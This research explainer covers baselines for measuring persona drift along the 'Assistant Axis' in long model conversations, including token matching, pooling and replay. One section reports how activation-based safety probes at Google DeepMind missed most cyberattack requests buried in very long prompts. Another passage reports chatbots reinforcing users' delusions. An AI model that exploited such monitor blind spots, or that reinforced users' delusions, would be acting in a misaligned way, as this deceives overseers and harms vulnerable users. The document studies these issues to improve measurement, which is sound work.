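# Length-matched, shuffled-turn and filler-content baselines for measuring activation drift in long chats

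## Why a drift curve needs a comparison conversation

Activation drift is the movement of a language model's internal state along a chosen direction as a conversation grows longer. Researchers study it because of persona drift, the tendency of chat models to move away from the character their developers gave them. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) traces work on persona drift back to Li and colleagues, who in 2024 found significant drift within eight rounds when a Llama 2 model chatted with itself. They examined the model's text, while newer studies compute a number from its internal activity at each reply and plot the results as a curve.

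A drift curve can fall because the conversation has pulled the model out of character, but it can also fall for other reasons. A chat at its fifteenth turn differs from its first turn in many ways besides subject, and several of them can change the measured value. Telling these causes apart requires a control, which is a second conversation that keeps some properties of the original and removes others.

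### Activations, projections and the curve

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step adds information from other tokens to each vector, and a small feed-forward network adds the result of further processing that vector on its own. The running total is called the residual stream. *Curved Inference* (2025) describes it as a path that each token follows through the layers. An activation, h, is the vector for one token after one layer.

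Many properties of a text correspond, at least roughly, to directions in the space of activations. A common way to find one is by contrast: average the activations over texts that have the property, average them over texts that lack it, and subtract. Scaled to length one, the difference is a direction v. The inner product ⟨h, v⟩ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives the extent of h along v. For a reply of n tokens the projection is the average

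p = (1/n) · (⟨h₁, v⟩ + ⟨h₂, v⟩ + … + ⟨hₙ, v⟩).

Averaging the activations before projecting them gives the same p. A drift curve plots p against the turn number or the number of tokens in the context. It follows only one dimension out of thousands, so the activations can move a lot in other dimensions while the curve stays flat.

### How the Assistant Axis is built

The direction that matters most here comes from *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), which used three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Lu and colleagues listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester, oracle and ghost. For each role, they wrote five system prompts (instructions that precede a chat) and combined them with 240 questions to get 1,200 replies. They used another language model to rate how fully the model took on the role in each reply, and kept a role if at least ten replies qualified.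 They then averaged the activations over all the tokens of the qualifying replies, usually at the middle layer, to get one vector per role.

They then asked the model the same 240 questions in its ordinary character, four times with a neutral system prompt and once with none, which gave another 1,200 replies. The Assistant Axis is the mean activation over these default replies minus the mean of the role vectors from full role-play. A high projection onto this axis means that the model's state resembles its default state. In a summary by the AI company Anthropic, evaluator, consultant and analyst are towards one end, and ghost, hermit and leviathan are towards the other. The direction also has some causal effect on behaviour, since pushing activations away from the assistant end made the models more likely to adopt other identities.

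In simulated chats, Lu and colleagues found that the projection fell much lower in therapy-like and philosophical conversations than in coding and writing ones.

The axis was built entirely from short exchanges, each with one question and one reply, sometimes preceded by a system prompt. Its construction doesn't establish what value p should have fifteen turns into an uneventful chat. Without that reference value, a drop in p is hard to interpret.

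### What else changes as a chat proceeds

While the subject of a conversation develops, the following change too.

- Each reply sits at a later token position than the one before it.
- The number of turns grows, and with it the number of turn markers, the special tokens with which a chat template opens and closes every message.
- Replies may get longer or shorter. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, found that models wrote longer replies after real coding sessions than after meaningless text of equal length. They measured the replies and not activations, but p is an average over a reply's tokens, so a change in length alters what goes into it.
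- The topic wanders, often from the practical to the personal.
- Phrases, formats and whole arguments recur.
- The model's own earlier replies become part of its input. One odd reply at turn three is context for every later turn.
- Some chats end, and an average over many chats loses them.

Because chats end at different turns, their average projection can slope even if none of them drifts. Lu and colleagues ran chats of up to 15 turns and, at each turn, averaged over the chats that had lasted that long, leaving out turns that fewer than ten chats reached. Suppose that half of a set of chats hold a constant projection of 10 and the other half a constant 6, and that the first half all finish by turn eight. The average then drops from 8 to 6, although no chat's projection changed. This example is invented, and nothing suggests that the effect explains their result, but averaging only the chats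 that reach the final turn would rule it out.

### How length alone could move a projection

Attention is the first possible cause of drift. At each token, the model scores the tokens it can attend to, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. As the context grows, more tokens share that total. If attention were even, a 100-token opening message would hold 20% of the weight in a context of 500 tokens and 1% in a context of 10,000. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that, while the scores stay within fixed bounds, every softmax weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of tokens. Real attention is far from even. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (Yang and Song, 2026) studies the attention sink, an early or special token that draws a large fraction of the weight even when it doesn't matter for the prediction. The other tokens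 divide the remaining weight, so the percentages above are a poor guide to any particular model.

In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) shows an effect of this kind in the activations themselves. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, followed both with the same human-written text, and measured the difference in activations. The difference shrank roughly as t^(−α), where t is the number of tokens since the prompt. In trained models, α was about 0.55 to 0.7 beyond the first layers. At α = 0.6, the difference falls to about a quarter when t grows tenfold. The difference also shrank in untrained networks of the same design, but more slowly, so part of the effect comes from the architecture. In an early training checkpoint, adding a bias to the attention scores to cancel the dilution also stopped the decay.

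In this experiment, the difference made by an early message fades. This result doesn't determine the sign of p, because the projection could rise or fall as the message loses influence. It also doesn't carry over directly to the Assistant Axis. The model in Lu and colleagues' chats had no system prompt, so there was no persona instruction to dilute, and any fading would have to involve early user messages or the model's own first replies.

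Position encoding could also contribute. Most current models use rotary encoding, which rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on position, so that a score should depend only on the distance between two tokens. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, found that absolute position still affects scores in two ways. A token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the softmax sum has more terms for later tokens. The first token, which can attend only to itself, also develops a fixed signature that later layers use. Most of the effect occurs at the start of a text. It fell about fourfold from the first five tokens to the next seven, halved again over the next stretch, and was small after 25 tokens. These figures are for attention scores in 256-token Wikipedia passages. If they hold for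 chats, the effect is already small by the second reply, which makes it a weak candidate for explaining a decline over fifteen turns.

The evidence is stronger over longer distances. In *Short Data, Long Context*, Huber, Chang and colleagues (2026) repeated one block of 2,048 tokens 64 times, filling a context of about 131,000 tokens, and compared the same token across the copies. Its activation differed between copies, and the gap was wider in later layers. The gap rose and fell with distance. Huber and colleagues attribute all of this to rotary encoding. That seems too strong, because rotary scores depend only on the distances between tokens, and if later copies could attend to earlier ones, they also had more text to attend to. For a drift curve, the exact cause matters less than the finding that identical words gave different activations further into the context.

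A drift curve could also move without any change in behaviour if activations changed in size. The projection p equals the length of h times the cosine of its angle to v, so if h grew by 10% without turning, p would also grow by 10%. The next layer's computation might hardly change, because modern models rescale activations before each layer. As *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains, this makes the result depend far more on an activation's direction than on its size. Typical sizes also differ between architectures, according to *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026), so a drop of two units in one model is not directly comparable to the same drop in another. Plotting the length of h beside the projection is an easy way to check whether activations grow or shrink over an ordinary chat, and dividing the projection by that length removes the effect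 of size.

### What experiments have shown so far

In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) give the cleanest demonstration that added text moves activations. They gave Gemma 2 2B a comment-classification task and, as a control, added padding equal in length to the prompts under study. Although the padding was not optimised for the task, it changed the residual activations, lowered the model's score, and reduced the accuracy of a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads activations) fitted without the padding. In early layers, most of the shift was common to all examples. A common shift would appear on a drift curve as an offset unless it were perpendicular to v.

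In *Shadows in the Attention*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) added snippets of text to questions over 15 rounds in six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. With both relevant and irrelevant snippets, the activation at the end of the prompt moved away from its starting point and levelled off after five to seven rounds. The study had no content-free condition, so length and content grew together. Even so, it suggests that quite different kinds of text can produce early movement followed by a plateau, which is a reason not to read too much into the shape of a curve.

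Length is known to change activations, but none of these experiments projected activations onto the Assistant Axis. Length may plausibly change this projection enough to account for a visible share of the drift, but that remains to be measured.

There is also good evidence that content accounts for much of the drift. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a direction for factuality in Gemma 3 27B, then fed the model prewritten conversations, one about its consciousness and one in which it came to describe itself as a god. At various points they appended yes/no questions and measured how well the direction separated true answers from false ones. The separation reversed for questions on the conversation's topic but held up fairly well for generic science questions. Both sets of questions followed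 the same text at the same depth, so length alone cannot explain why only one set reversed. Length could still have shifted both sets by the same amount, which a measure of separation would miss.

Lu and colleagues found that the text of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variance in the next reply's position on the Assistant Axis, but only about 10% of the variance in the change from the previous reply. The first figure would be less likely if drift depended only on the number of tokens in the chat. However, the effects of message content and conversation length are hard to separate if users' messages grow more intense later in a chat.

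### Dividing up the observed change

Call the chat whose drift is to be explained the target conversation. For a single chat, or a fixed set of chats that all run to the end, the change from the first turn to turn T is

p(T) − p(1) = content + order + length + read-out.

Content is the effect of what the messages say, and order is the effect of the sequence they come in. Length is the effect of having more text and turns in the context, whatever they contain. Read-out covers changes in where and on what text the researcher takes the measurement, which can have a large effect. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), moving the reading from a template token to the last token of an answer made the extracted direction more than eleven times as long.

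The plus signs promise more than the model's arithmetic can deliver. Take content and length alone, and suppose that in a short context an emotional message lowers p by 2, that padding by itself lowers it by 1, and that the two together lower it by 1.5, because the padding dilutes the message. The separate effects add up to −3 and the observed change is −1.5. The missing +1.5 is an interaction, a part of the result that exists only when both factors are present:

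interaction = (change with both) − (change with content alone) − (change with length alone).

The numbers are made up, but Xiang's measurements give a reason to expect something like them, since the trace of an early message fades as more text follows it. Order can interact with length for a similar reason. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) reports that tokens near the beginning and end of a context have the most influence, so moving a message may matter much more in a long chat than in a short one. Ruscio and colleagues face the same problem on a smaller scale. They treat the two sources of positional leakage as additive and state that this is an assumption.

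Interactions also change what a subtraction measures. In the example, subtracting the padding effect from the total leaves −0.5, which is the effect of the emotional message when the context is already long. This is a quarter of the message's effect in a short context. Both figures are correct, but they measure different effects, so a researcher has to decide which one to study.

A null conversation is a comparison chat that keeps some of the target's properties and removes the one under test. Three kinds are either in use or easy to construct. A benign length-matched chat is a coherent, ordinary conversation with the same length and turn structure as the target but without the content suspected of causing drift. A shuffled-turn transcript contains the target's own messages in a different order. Filler is neutral or meaningless text that pads the context to the target's length with as little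 content as possible.

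## Deciding what to hold equal and where to measure

The right null conversation depends on the claim. If a user's emotional disclosures push a model away from its assistant persona, the projection should stay higher in a benign, length-matched chat without them. To test whether the disclosures matter only because they build up gradually, a researcher needs a shuffled-turn transcript. Filler is enough if the claim is only that drift takes more than a large amount of text.

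The procedure is to write the claim as "p changes because of X", list everything else that could change p, and build a conversation that differs from the target in X and as little else as possible. Something else always changes too. The table shows what each baseline does to nine properties of the target, assuming that filler replaces both the user's and the model's messages.

| Property | Benign length-matched chat | Shuffled-turn transcript | Filler |
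|---|---|---|---|
| Token count | preserved | preserved | preserved |
| Number of turns | preserved | preserved | depends on construction |
| Role markers | preserved | depends on construction | depends on construction |
| Vocabulary | depends on construction | preserved | destroyed |
| Topic | depends on construction | preserved | destroyed |
| Local coherence | preserved | depends on construction | depends on construction |
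| Natural order of messages | preserved | destroyed | destroyed |
| Last user message | depends on construction | depends on construction | depends on construction |
| The model's own style | depends on construction | preserved | destroyed |

Each message in a chat has role markers that show who is speaking. A fifteen-turn chat has thirty messages, so a single block of filler of the same length has far fewer role markers. Shuffling whole exchanges, each a user message with its reply, keeps the two roles alternating, while shuffling single messages can put two user messages in a row. The shuffled transcript has the same total length as the target, but it may be longer or shorter after five turns because the messages are in a different order.

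Whether a benign chat can keep the target chat's topic and vocabulary depends on X. If X is emotional tone, the benign user can describe the same divorce calmly, which keeps the topic and many of the words. If X is the topic itself, both must change. Filler removes topic, vocabulary, order and style together, so you cannot tell from a difference between target and filler which of them mattered.

The last user message needs the most care because it predicted the next reply's position well in Lu and colleagues' chats. If the conversations being compared (the arms) end on different messages, the result may mostly reflect those messages. A researcher can end every arm on the same message, but one that makes sense after the target may make no sense after filler, and that mismatch could itself move p.

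### Counting length in the model's own tokens

Length has to match in the tokens that the measured model reads, because attention and position encoding work on tokens. The chat template joins the messages and their markers into one string, which a tokenizer then splits into tokens. Tokenizers differ between model families, and Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* describes two chat models that mark messages differently despite sharing a base model.

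Templates can also insert and delete text. According to Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025), the Qwen 2.5 template has a default system prompt, but the Qwen 3 template doesn't. With reasoning switched off, the Qwen 3 template inserts an empty reasoning block before the reply. With reasoning on, it deletes the reasoning from replies that came before the latest ordinary user message. If ten replies each contain 800 tokens of reasoning and 200 tokens of answer, a saved log holds 10,000 tokens from the model, but only 2,000 of them remain in the model's context at the eleventh user message. A benign chat with 10,000 tokens of visible replies would be far too long to serve as a length-matched baseline.

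Counting tokens after applying the chat template avoids these errors. Hugging Face also warns that tokenising the formatted text separately can duplicate special tokens, such as the start-of-text token. An extra start token hardly changes the length, but if only one arm has it, the arms differ in the part of the context where attention sinks often form.

Word counts are a poor substitute for token counts. A common rule of thumb equates one token with 0.75 words. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) reports averages closer to 0.6 words per token for the 10,000 most frequent English words with some tokenizers, including those of DeepSeek and Mistral. For words drawn at random from a large English word list, the figure was 0.35 to 0.45. A 6,000-word text would be 8,000 tokens by the rule of thumb, 10,000 at 0.6 and 15,000 at 0.4.

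Matching by characters leaves token counts unequal when the two texts are of different kinds. Essays hold about 25% more characters per token than technical prose, according to Roberts and colleagues, so a technical chat with as many characters as a 10,000-token essay-like target has about 12,500 tokens. The gap can be larger with filler. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), random text took 0.542 tokens per character and English took 0.344, so 30,000 characters would make about 16,300 tokens of random text but only 10,300 of English.

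Ding and colleagues matched their filler to real coding sessions by number of characters and turns. The filler resembled lorem ipsum, a mock Latin text. It probably tokenizes more like English than random characters do, but the filler and the real sessions may still have differed in token count by an unknown amount.

Matching turn counts alone is worse, because fifteen short replies of comfort might fill 3,000 tokens, while fifteen replies full of code might fill 12,000.

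Researchers who study several models have to check that the token counts match for each one. Roberts and colleagues found that characters per token varied between tokenizers by 20% to 50% for most kinds of text. A chat and its filler that match under one tokenizer may not match under another, because their token counts may not change by the same factor. The counts also have to match at every turn where the researcher measures p, not just at the end.

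### Natural replies and fixed questions

Once the lengths match, the researcher has to decide which tokens to measure. One option is to average over each natural reply, as Lu and colleagues do. This average covers the text that users receive, and it can detect drift that appears only when the model answers that particular chat's messages. But the measured text differs between arms, and a comforting paragraph and a block of Python may well have different projections regardless of what came before them.

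Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, show one way to check whether the text alone explains a difference. They fitted a direction in Gemma 3 27B that predicts which tasks the model prefers. They supplied ready-made replies to harmful and harmless requests and measured the projection onto it at the end of each reply. Harmful replies scored 4.52 lower than harmless ones under the default persona, but 1.15 higher under a prompt for an evil persona.

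As a baseline, they fitted the same kind of predictor to a separate text-encoding model's output for the same conversations. The baseline's difference shrank from −3.23 to −1.01 but kept its sign, so the encoder's output doesn't explain the reversal. The baseline was a meaningful test because its scores for true and false statements did reverse when the prompt was an instruction to lie. In a drift study, a researcher could predict p from encodings of the replies, subtract the prediction, and check whether target and null still differ.

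The alternative is to use a fixed probe question. At each chosen turn, the researcher copies the context in every arm, appends the same question to each copy, takes the measurement and discards the copies. Ding and colleagues also discard their copies, since a question left in the chat would influence everything after it. Because the question is the same in every arm, any difference in p must come from the text before it.

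The researcher still has to choose where to read the activations. It is unclear what a projection onto the Assistant Axis means on the question itself, because the question is in a user message and the axis comes from activations on model replies. If the model answers freely, the measured text differs between arms again. *SPASM* (2026) uses free answers: at set turns, a model playing a persona answers the same questions about its concerns, emotions and motivation. The drift score is the distance between the encodings of each answer and the answer given before the chat, so it measures changes in text rather than activations.

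Lampinen and colleagues avoid the problem by supplying both possible answers to their yes/no questions. They read the activation on the answer word and use an otherwise empty context as the baseline. A study of the Assistant Axis could do the same with a fixed reply of a sentence or two.

Natural replies can drift even when replies to a fixed, neutral probe question show no drift. Part of the drift in natural replies may be a reaction to the latest message, which the probe question replaces at the end of the context. If only the natural replies drift, the recent messages are the likely cause. If the replies to the probe question drift too, something in the context carries over to an unrelated request.

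The probe question can also change p. In Lu and colleagues' chats, practical how-to questions and bounded tasks kept replies near the assistant end of the axis, while demands that the model reflect on its own processes moved them away. A how-to probe might therefore raise p in every arm and hide drift, and a probe about the model's inner life might lower p even without drift.

The sentence that introduces a probe can affect the result. Ding and colleagues preceded each probe with a request to set the coding task aside for a brief, unrelated question. When they removed this request after a real coding session, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score for assistant-like answers rose from 0.66 to 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 3. These scores rate the text of the answers, not activations. Subtracting one arm from another cancels such an effect only if it is equally large in both, and it may not be, because a request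 to set coding aside makes little sense after lorem ipsum. The effect nearly cancelled in this test, where the gap between the filler and coding arms was 1.18 without the request and about 1.1 with it. Using several probes, with and without an introduction, would show whether that holds elsewhere.

### How pooling can create a length effect

Pooling turns the activations of many tokens into one number. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes three methods: using only the last token, averaging the scores of all tokens, and attention pooling, in which a trained component gives each token a weight. Some detectors use the highest score instead.

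The mean and the maximum respond differently to length. Imagine that each of n tokens has a score drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The expected mean of the scores is 0 for every n. The expected maximum grows, because more draws give more chances of an extreme value. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, approximate it as

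E[max] ≈ (0.2069 · ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴.

This gives about 2.5 for n = 100, 3.2 for 1,000 and 3.9 for 10,000. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives 2.508 for n = 100 and an upper bound of √(2 ln n) for any n, so the maximum grows slowly.

By symmetry, the expected minimum falls from −2.5 to −3.2 as a reply grows from 100 to 1,000 tokens. A researcher who plotted the lowest projection in each reply would see a drop of 0.7 standard deviations even if the replies had only become longer. Neighbouring tokens usually have similar activations, so the real drop would probably be smaller.

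Averaging has a different problem because it dilutes brief changes in long replies. If 20 tokens of a reply are out of character and score 5 lower than the others, the mean falls by 1 in a reply of 100 tokens but by only 0.1 in a reply of 1,000. If the opening words of a reply typically score higher than the rest, the mean also tends to fall as replies get longer, because the opening makes up a smaller share of the reply.

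In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Most of the probes were trained without very long prompts. The researchers then tested them on harmful and harmless requests combined with whole code repositories, and the harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

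| Pooling | Long attacks missed | False alarms on harmless long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over all tokens (linear probe) | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Maximum over single tokens (three versions) | 0.0–0.4% | 7.76%, 43.97% and 82.14% |
| Maximum over ten-token averages | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention-weighted average, trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |

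On short attacks, the mean-pooled probe missed 13.69% and the attention probe 9.98%, so the extra text accounts for most of their failures. Taking the maximum over single tokens nearly eliminated the misses but caused many false alarms. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected slides a ten-token window along the prompt, computes a weighted average at each position and keeps the highest average. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

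Under the normal model above, averaging over windows helps because it makes the extremes smaller. The average of ten independent scores has a standard deviation of about 0.32. With separate ten-token windows, the expected maximum is about 0.79 for 1,000 tokens (100 windows) and about 1.03 for 10,000 tokens (1,000 windows), a rise of roughly 0.23, compared with 0.61 for single tokens. Averaging does not shrink a real signal that fills a whole window.

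These probes search for a short request in an enormous prompt, while a drift curve usually follows one reply at a time, so error rates this extreme are unlikely to carry over. The warning applies most directly to pooling over the whole context. Averaging is also not always better than taking the maximum. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) tested detectors of false statements in model answers and found that max pooling beat mean pooling on long answers. With Mistral-Nemo, its lead in detection accuracy (AUC) grew from 8.1 points at a limit of 256 tokens to 12.1 points at 1,024. The prompts and the proportion of false answers also changed, so length may not be the reason.

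For a drift curve, it is safest to average activations over the same number of tokens in every arm and at every turn, for example the first 100 tokens of each reply. A fixed question with a supplied answer meets this condition automatically.

### Replay or live generation

A chat can be generated live, with the model writing its own replies, usually to a person or to another model that plays the user, or it can be replayed to the model as a finished transcript. Live chats are better suited to claims about how a model drifts in use, because only they let the model's odd replies affect the rest of the conversation. Lu and colleagues ran their chats live. However, live replies vary in length, and the user's messages have to fit them. Lampinen and colleagues had to adjust some of the user's messages when they repeated a scripted conversation live, though the results were similar.

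Replay gives exact control over every token, and it is the only way to run the shuffled-turn and filler-content nulls. If the model wrote fresh replies to reordered messages, the result would no longer be a reordering of the target. If filler replaces the model's replies, the model isn't writing those turns live. A study that uses either null therefore has to replay the target as well. Otherwise, the difference between the arms may include an effect of who wrote the replies.

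Weak evidence suggests that authorship matters. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) trains models to interpret another model's activations. Replacing web text in part of the training data with reasoning written by the model being interpreted raised the test score from 0.244 to 0.274. But reasoning and web text differ in more than authorship, so authorship may not explain the gain. Ding and colleagues gave all 23 models in their comparison a session written by Claude, and they acknowledge that drift in response to a model's own replies remains untested.

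A researcher can combine much of the realism of live chats with the control of replay by having the model first write the target and benign chats live. The researcher then saves both and replays them along with the shuffled and filler versions. Apart from small rounding differences, a language model computes the same activations for a sequence of tokens whether it is writing or reading them. Replaying a model's own transcript therefore loses almost nothing, unless the chat template deletes earlier reasoning. In that case, the model wrote each reply with its reasoning in the context but reads the reply back without that reasoning. Switching reasoning off in every arm, from the first live chat onwards, removes this mismatch.

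## Building benign conversations of equal length

Researchers use a benign length-matched chat to estimate how far the projection p would have moved in an equally long but uneventful conversation. To build one, they have to decide what counts as uneventful and then match the lengths.

### A matching procedure

These steps assume that a second language model plays the user and that the researcher generates both chats live before replaying them.

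1. Define the ordinary population, such as people who want help with code, before computing any projections.
2. Generate the target chat and record the token count of every message after applying the chat template.
3. Start a benign chat with the same simulated-user model and the same instructions, changing only the user's persona and topic.
4. At each turn, draw several replies from the model under study and keep the one closest in length to the target's reply at that turn.
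5. Stop after the same number of turns as the target. Reject the chat if its running token total is more than 5% off at any measured turn.
6. Check the user's messages for emotional or self-reflective content.
7. Repeat until each target has at least 19 benign chats.

The 5% tolerance is only a starting point, because the right value depends on how steeply p changes with length in benign chats. If p changes by b per 1,000 tokens, a mismatch of m thousand tokens shifts the difference between the arms by about b × m. For example, if p falls by 0.1 per 1,000 tokens, a 5% mismatch in a 10,000-token chat is 500 tokens and shifts the difference by 0.05. That hardly matters for a drift of 2 but is a quarter of a drift of 0.2. These numbers are invented, but a researcher can estimate b from benign chats of different lengths.

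Choosing replies by length may also select for style, since the shortest replies to a programming question may be the ones without code. Comparing p between the kept and discarded candidates would show whether it does. Asking the model for short answers would be easier, but then the two arms would have different instructions.

A target that is no different from 19 benign chats still has a one in 20 chance of having the lowest p in the group. With only five benign chats, the chance is one in six, so even the lowest rank would be weak evidence.

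The same model has to play the user in both arms because models influence each other's style. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* compares text encodings of replies from 20-turn debates between pairs of models. Partners moved towards each other's usual style, but Claude Haiku had a strong influence on other models, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. If one model played the distressed users and another played the programmers, part of the difference in p could come from those two models' own habits.

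Picking target chats for their strong drift is also risky. Extreme cases tend to look milder on a second run because chance helped make them extreme. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) selected stretches of real chats in which chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, had reinforced users' delusions. When they gave GPT-4o the same messages again, a judge model found delusional behaviour in 50.3% of its replies, compared with 86.2% of the originals. They expected a drop because of how they had selected the chats, although missing system prompts or memory features may also have contributed. Choosing target chats by topic avoids this problem.

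### Screening for hidden content

Lu and colleagues grouped the user messages in their chats by meaning and found which groups preceded the lowest projections. These were demands for self-reflection, demands that the model describe what its experience is like, requests to write in a particular voice, and emotional disclosures. Researchers can screen benign chats for the same kinds of message.

Emotional topics and questions about the model are common in ordinary chats. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) uses 102 everyday questions from a collection of real users' chats with language models. Most are requests for things like shortbread recipes and travel plans, but one user feels a little down and wants help, another has sugar cravings in early sobriety, and others want to know who made the model or what data it can access.

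Lu and colleagues' coding and writing chats also had some emotional content. A language model wrote the conversation topics and was instructed to include the user's mental state. In one sample coding topic, a student is anxious because a partner is counting on them. In a writing topic, an editor's mind is racing three hours before a print deadline.

A judge model can screen the chats first, with a person reading a sample of its decisions. Rejecting a whole chat is better than deleting messages from it, because a deletion leaves a gap in the conversation. The screening must not use the projection, because a researcher who throws out benign chats with a low p will get a flat baseline whatever the model does.

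A strict screen that removes all stress also makes the baseline unrepresentative of ordinary coding chats, because real programmers are sometimes stressed. Reporting results with and without the screen shows how much it affects them.

### The four-domain experiment as a length control

The coding and writing chats that Lu and colleagues compared with therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI are the closest thing to a benign baseline for the Assistant Axis. For each of these four domains, they wrote five user personas and had the language model Kimi K2 generate 20 topics per persona, for 100 chats per domain. They ran these chats with each of Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as the simulated user, so each of the three target models took part in 1,200 chats of up to 15 turns. People read the transcripts to check that the conversations seemed natural.

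The coding and writing chats drifted only slightly and generally stayed within the range typical of the assistant, unlike the therapy and philosophy chats. Lu and colleagues report this pattern for all three target models and all three simulated users, with some variation. For example, Llama drifted most in philosophy and was most stable in writing.

How well the ordinary chats control for length depends on what the design held equal.

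| Property | Ordinary chats compared with therapy and philosophy chats |
|---|---|
| Target model, without a system prompt | same |
| Simulated-user model | same |
| Instructions to the simulated user | same apart from domain, persona and topic |
| Maximum number of turns | same (15) |
| Actual number of turns | free to vary |
| Length of user messages | similar, usually two sentences at most |
| Length of replies | free to vary |
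| Topic and tone | different |

Since the user messages were so short, the replies probably made up most of the tokens, and Lu and colleagues don't describe any step to equalise reply length. Coding replies may well have been longer than comforting ones, because they often contain blocks of code. If so, the mismatch strengthens the result, since the coding chats had more text and still drifted less. If coding replies were shorter, length could explain part of the difference in drift. Token counts for each domain would show which was the case.

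Lu and colleagues also repeated the analysis with the main direction along which their role vectors vary, which is similar to the Assistant Axis. On this direction, therapy and philosophy chats sometimes had low projections from the start, when there was hardly any context. That looks like an effect of content rather than length. It is a reason to compare changes since the first turn as well as levels, because two domains can differ in level without either drifting.

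### What short chats do to the average

The simulated user could end a chat early but was instructed to do so only as a last resort. If all 1,200 chats had run the full 15 turns, each target model would have received 18,000 user messages, but Lu and colleagues analysed 15,000. If that figure covers every message, the average chat lasted 12.5 turns. That average would result if, for example, a quarter of the chats ended after turn five, or half ended after turn ten, and the rest ran to full length.

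An average over only the chats still running can slope without any drift, as in the earlier example of chats that stay constant at 10 and 6. If a fraction f has already ended, this average differs from the average over all chats by

f × (mean p of continuing chats − mean p that ended chats would have had).

In that example, the difference is 0.5 × (6 − 10) = −2. With real chats, researchers cannot observe the second mean, so they cannot simply correct for the difference.

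The bias may also differ between domains, because a coding task can be finished but a discussion of machine consciousness has no natural end. If the most businesslike coding chats ended first, the coding curve would fall towards the end, which would make the ordinary chats look less stable than they were and narrow the gap between domains. If chats ended because the model had started to behave oddly, the bias would be in the opposite direction.

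Lu and colleagues left out turns that fewer than ten chats reached, which removes the noisiest points but not the selection effect. A point based on ten chats also has a standard error about three times that of one based on 100 chats with the same spread.

Matching each benign chat to a target chat with the same number of turns ensures that both drop out of their groups' averages at the same turn, but they may still end for different reasons. A therapy chat may end at turn eight because the user has given up, while the coding chat matched to it ends because the bug is fixed. Running every chat to the final turn, without letting the simulated user stop early, avoids this problem, although some conversations may have to continue past their natural end.

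The coding and writing chats are therefore a good control for the simulated user and the general conversation format, but a weaker one for length, because neither the token counts nor the final number of turns matched.

### Benign chats are not a zero line

In benign chats, p can evidently move in either direction, so not all movement in the target can be counted as drift. Lu and colleagues found slight drift in ordinary chats. Gemma also showed some drift in writing chats, which they attribute to users asking for particular creative voices. On the related direction, some writing chats began low and then rose towards the assistant end.

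Luz de Araujo and colleagues studied much longer dialogues, though they measured behaviour and not activations. They told seven models to play eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and a vampire, and also ran each model without a persona. Each dialogue lasted over 100 rounds, longer than 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat, a large collection of real chats. In each dialogue, the user either interviewed the character or asked the everyday questions described above. A judge model rated whether the replies fitted the character's knowledge and style and stayed in character.

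The ratings fell in both the everyday dialogues and the interviews, but faster in the everyday dialogues, where they were significantly below their starting level by round seven and never recovered. In the interviews, they became significantly worse only in the final rounds. Because rounds are a poor measure of length, Luz de Araujo and colleagues also plotted the ratings against dialogue length, and the difference remained. The longest dialogue had about 60,000 tokens with one Nemotron model and 110,000 with one Qwen model, although some of this gap may come from their different tokenizers.

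As the models lost their characters, their replies became more like those of the same model without a persona. If the Assistant Axis follows this behaviour, an everyday chat would raise p in a model that begins in character. Subtracting the benign chat would then make the estimated drift larger. For example, a change of −2 in the target chat and +1 in the benign chat gives a residual drift of −3. The models in Lu and colleagues' chats had no persona prompt, so p was less likely to rise in them, but many commercial chatbots have one.

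A chat can also drift far without a distressed user or an assigned character. In *Attractor States*, two copies of a model debated each of 20 controversial topics. The text encodings of different models' replies started in a shared region, and then each model's replies settled into a separate one. This also happened when both copies had a neutral role rather than arguing for or against a claim, and repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar places. The paper also describes Anthropic's finding that at least 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 went from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic communication.

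Debates on controversial topics are hardly benign, and two copies of one model are an unusual pair. But any experiment with a simulated user is a conversation between models, so it could also tend toward a particular end point. If that end point doesn't depend on the topic, benign chats with the same simulated user should show some of the same drift. The benign chats therefore need their own drift curve, including its slope and spread.

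### What counts as neutral

The easiest benign chat to produce is one about an unrelated task, as in one arm of Ding and colleagues' study. Such a chat is unlikely to contain the suspected cause by accident, but it differs from the target chat in so many ways that a gap in p shows only that something other than length matters.

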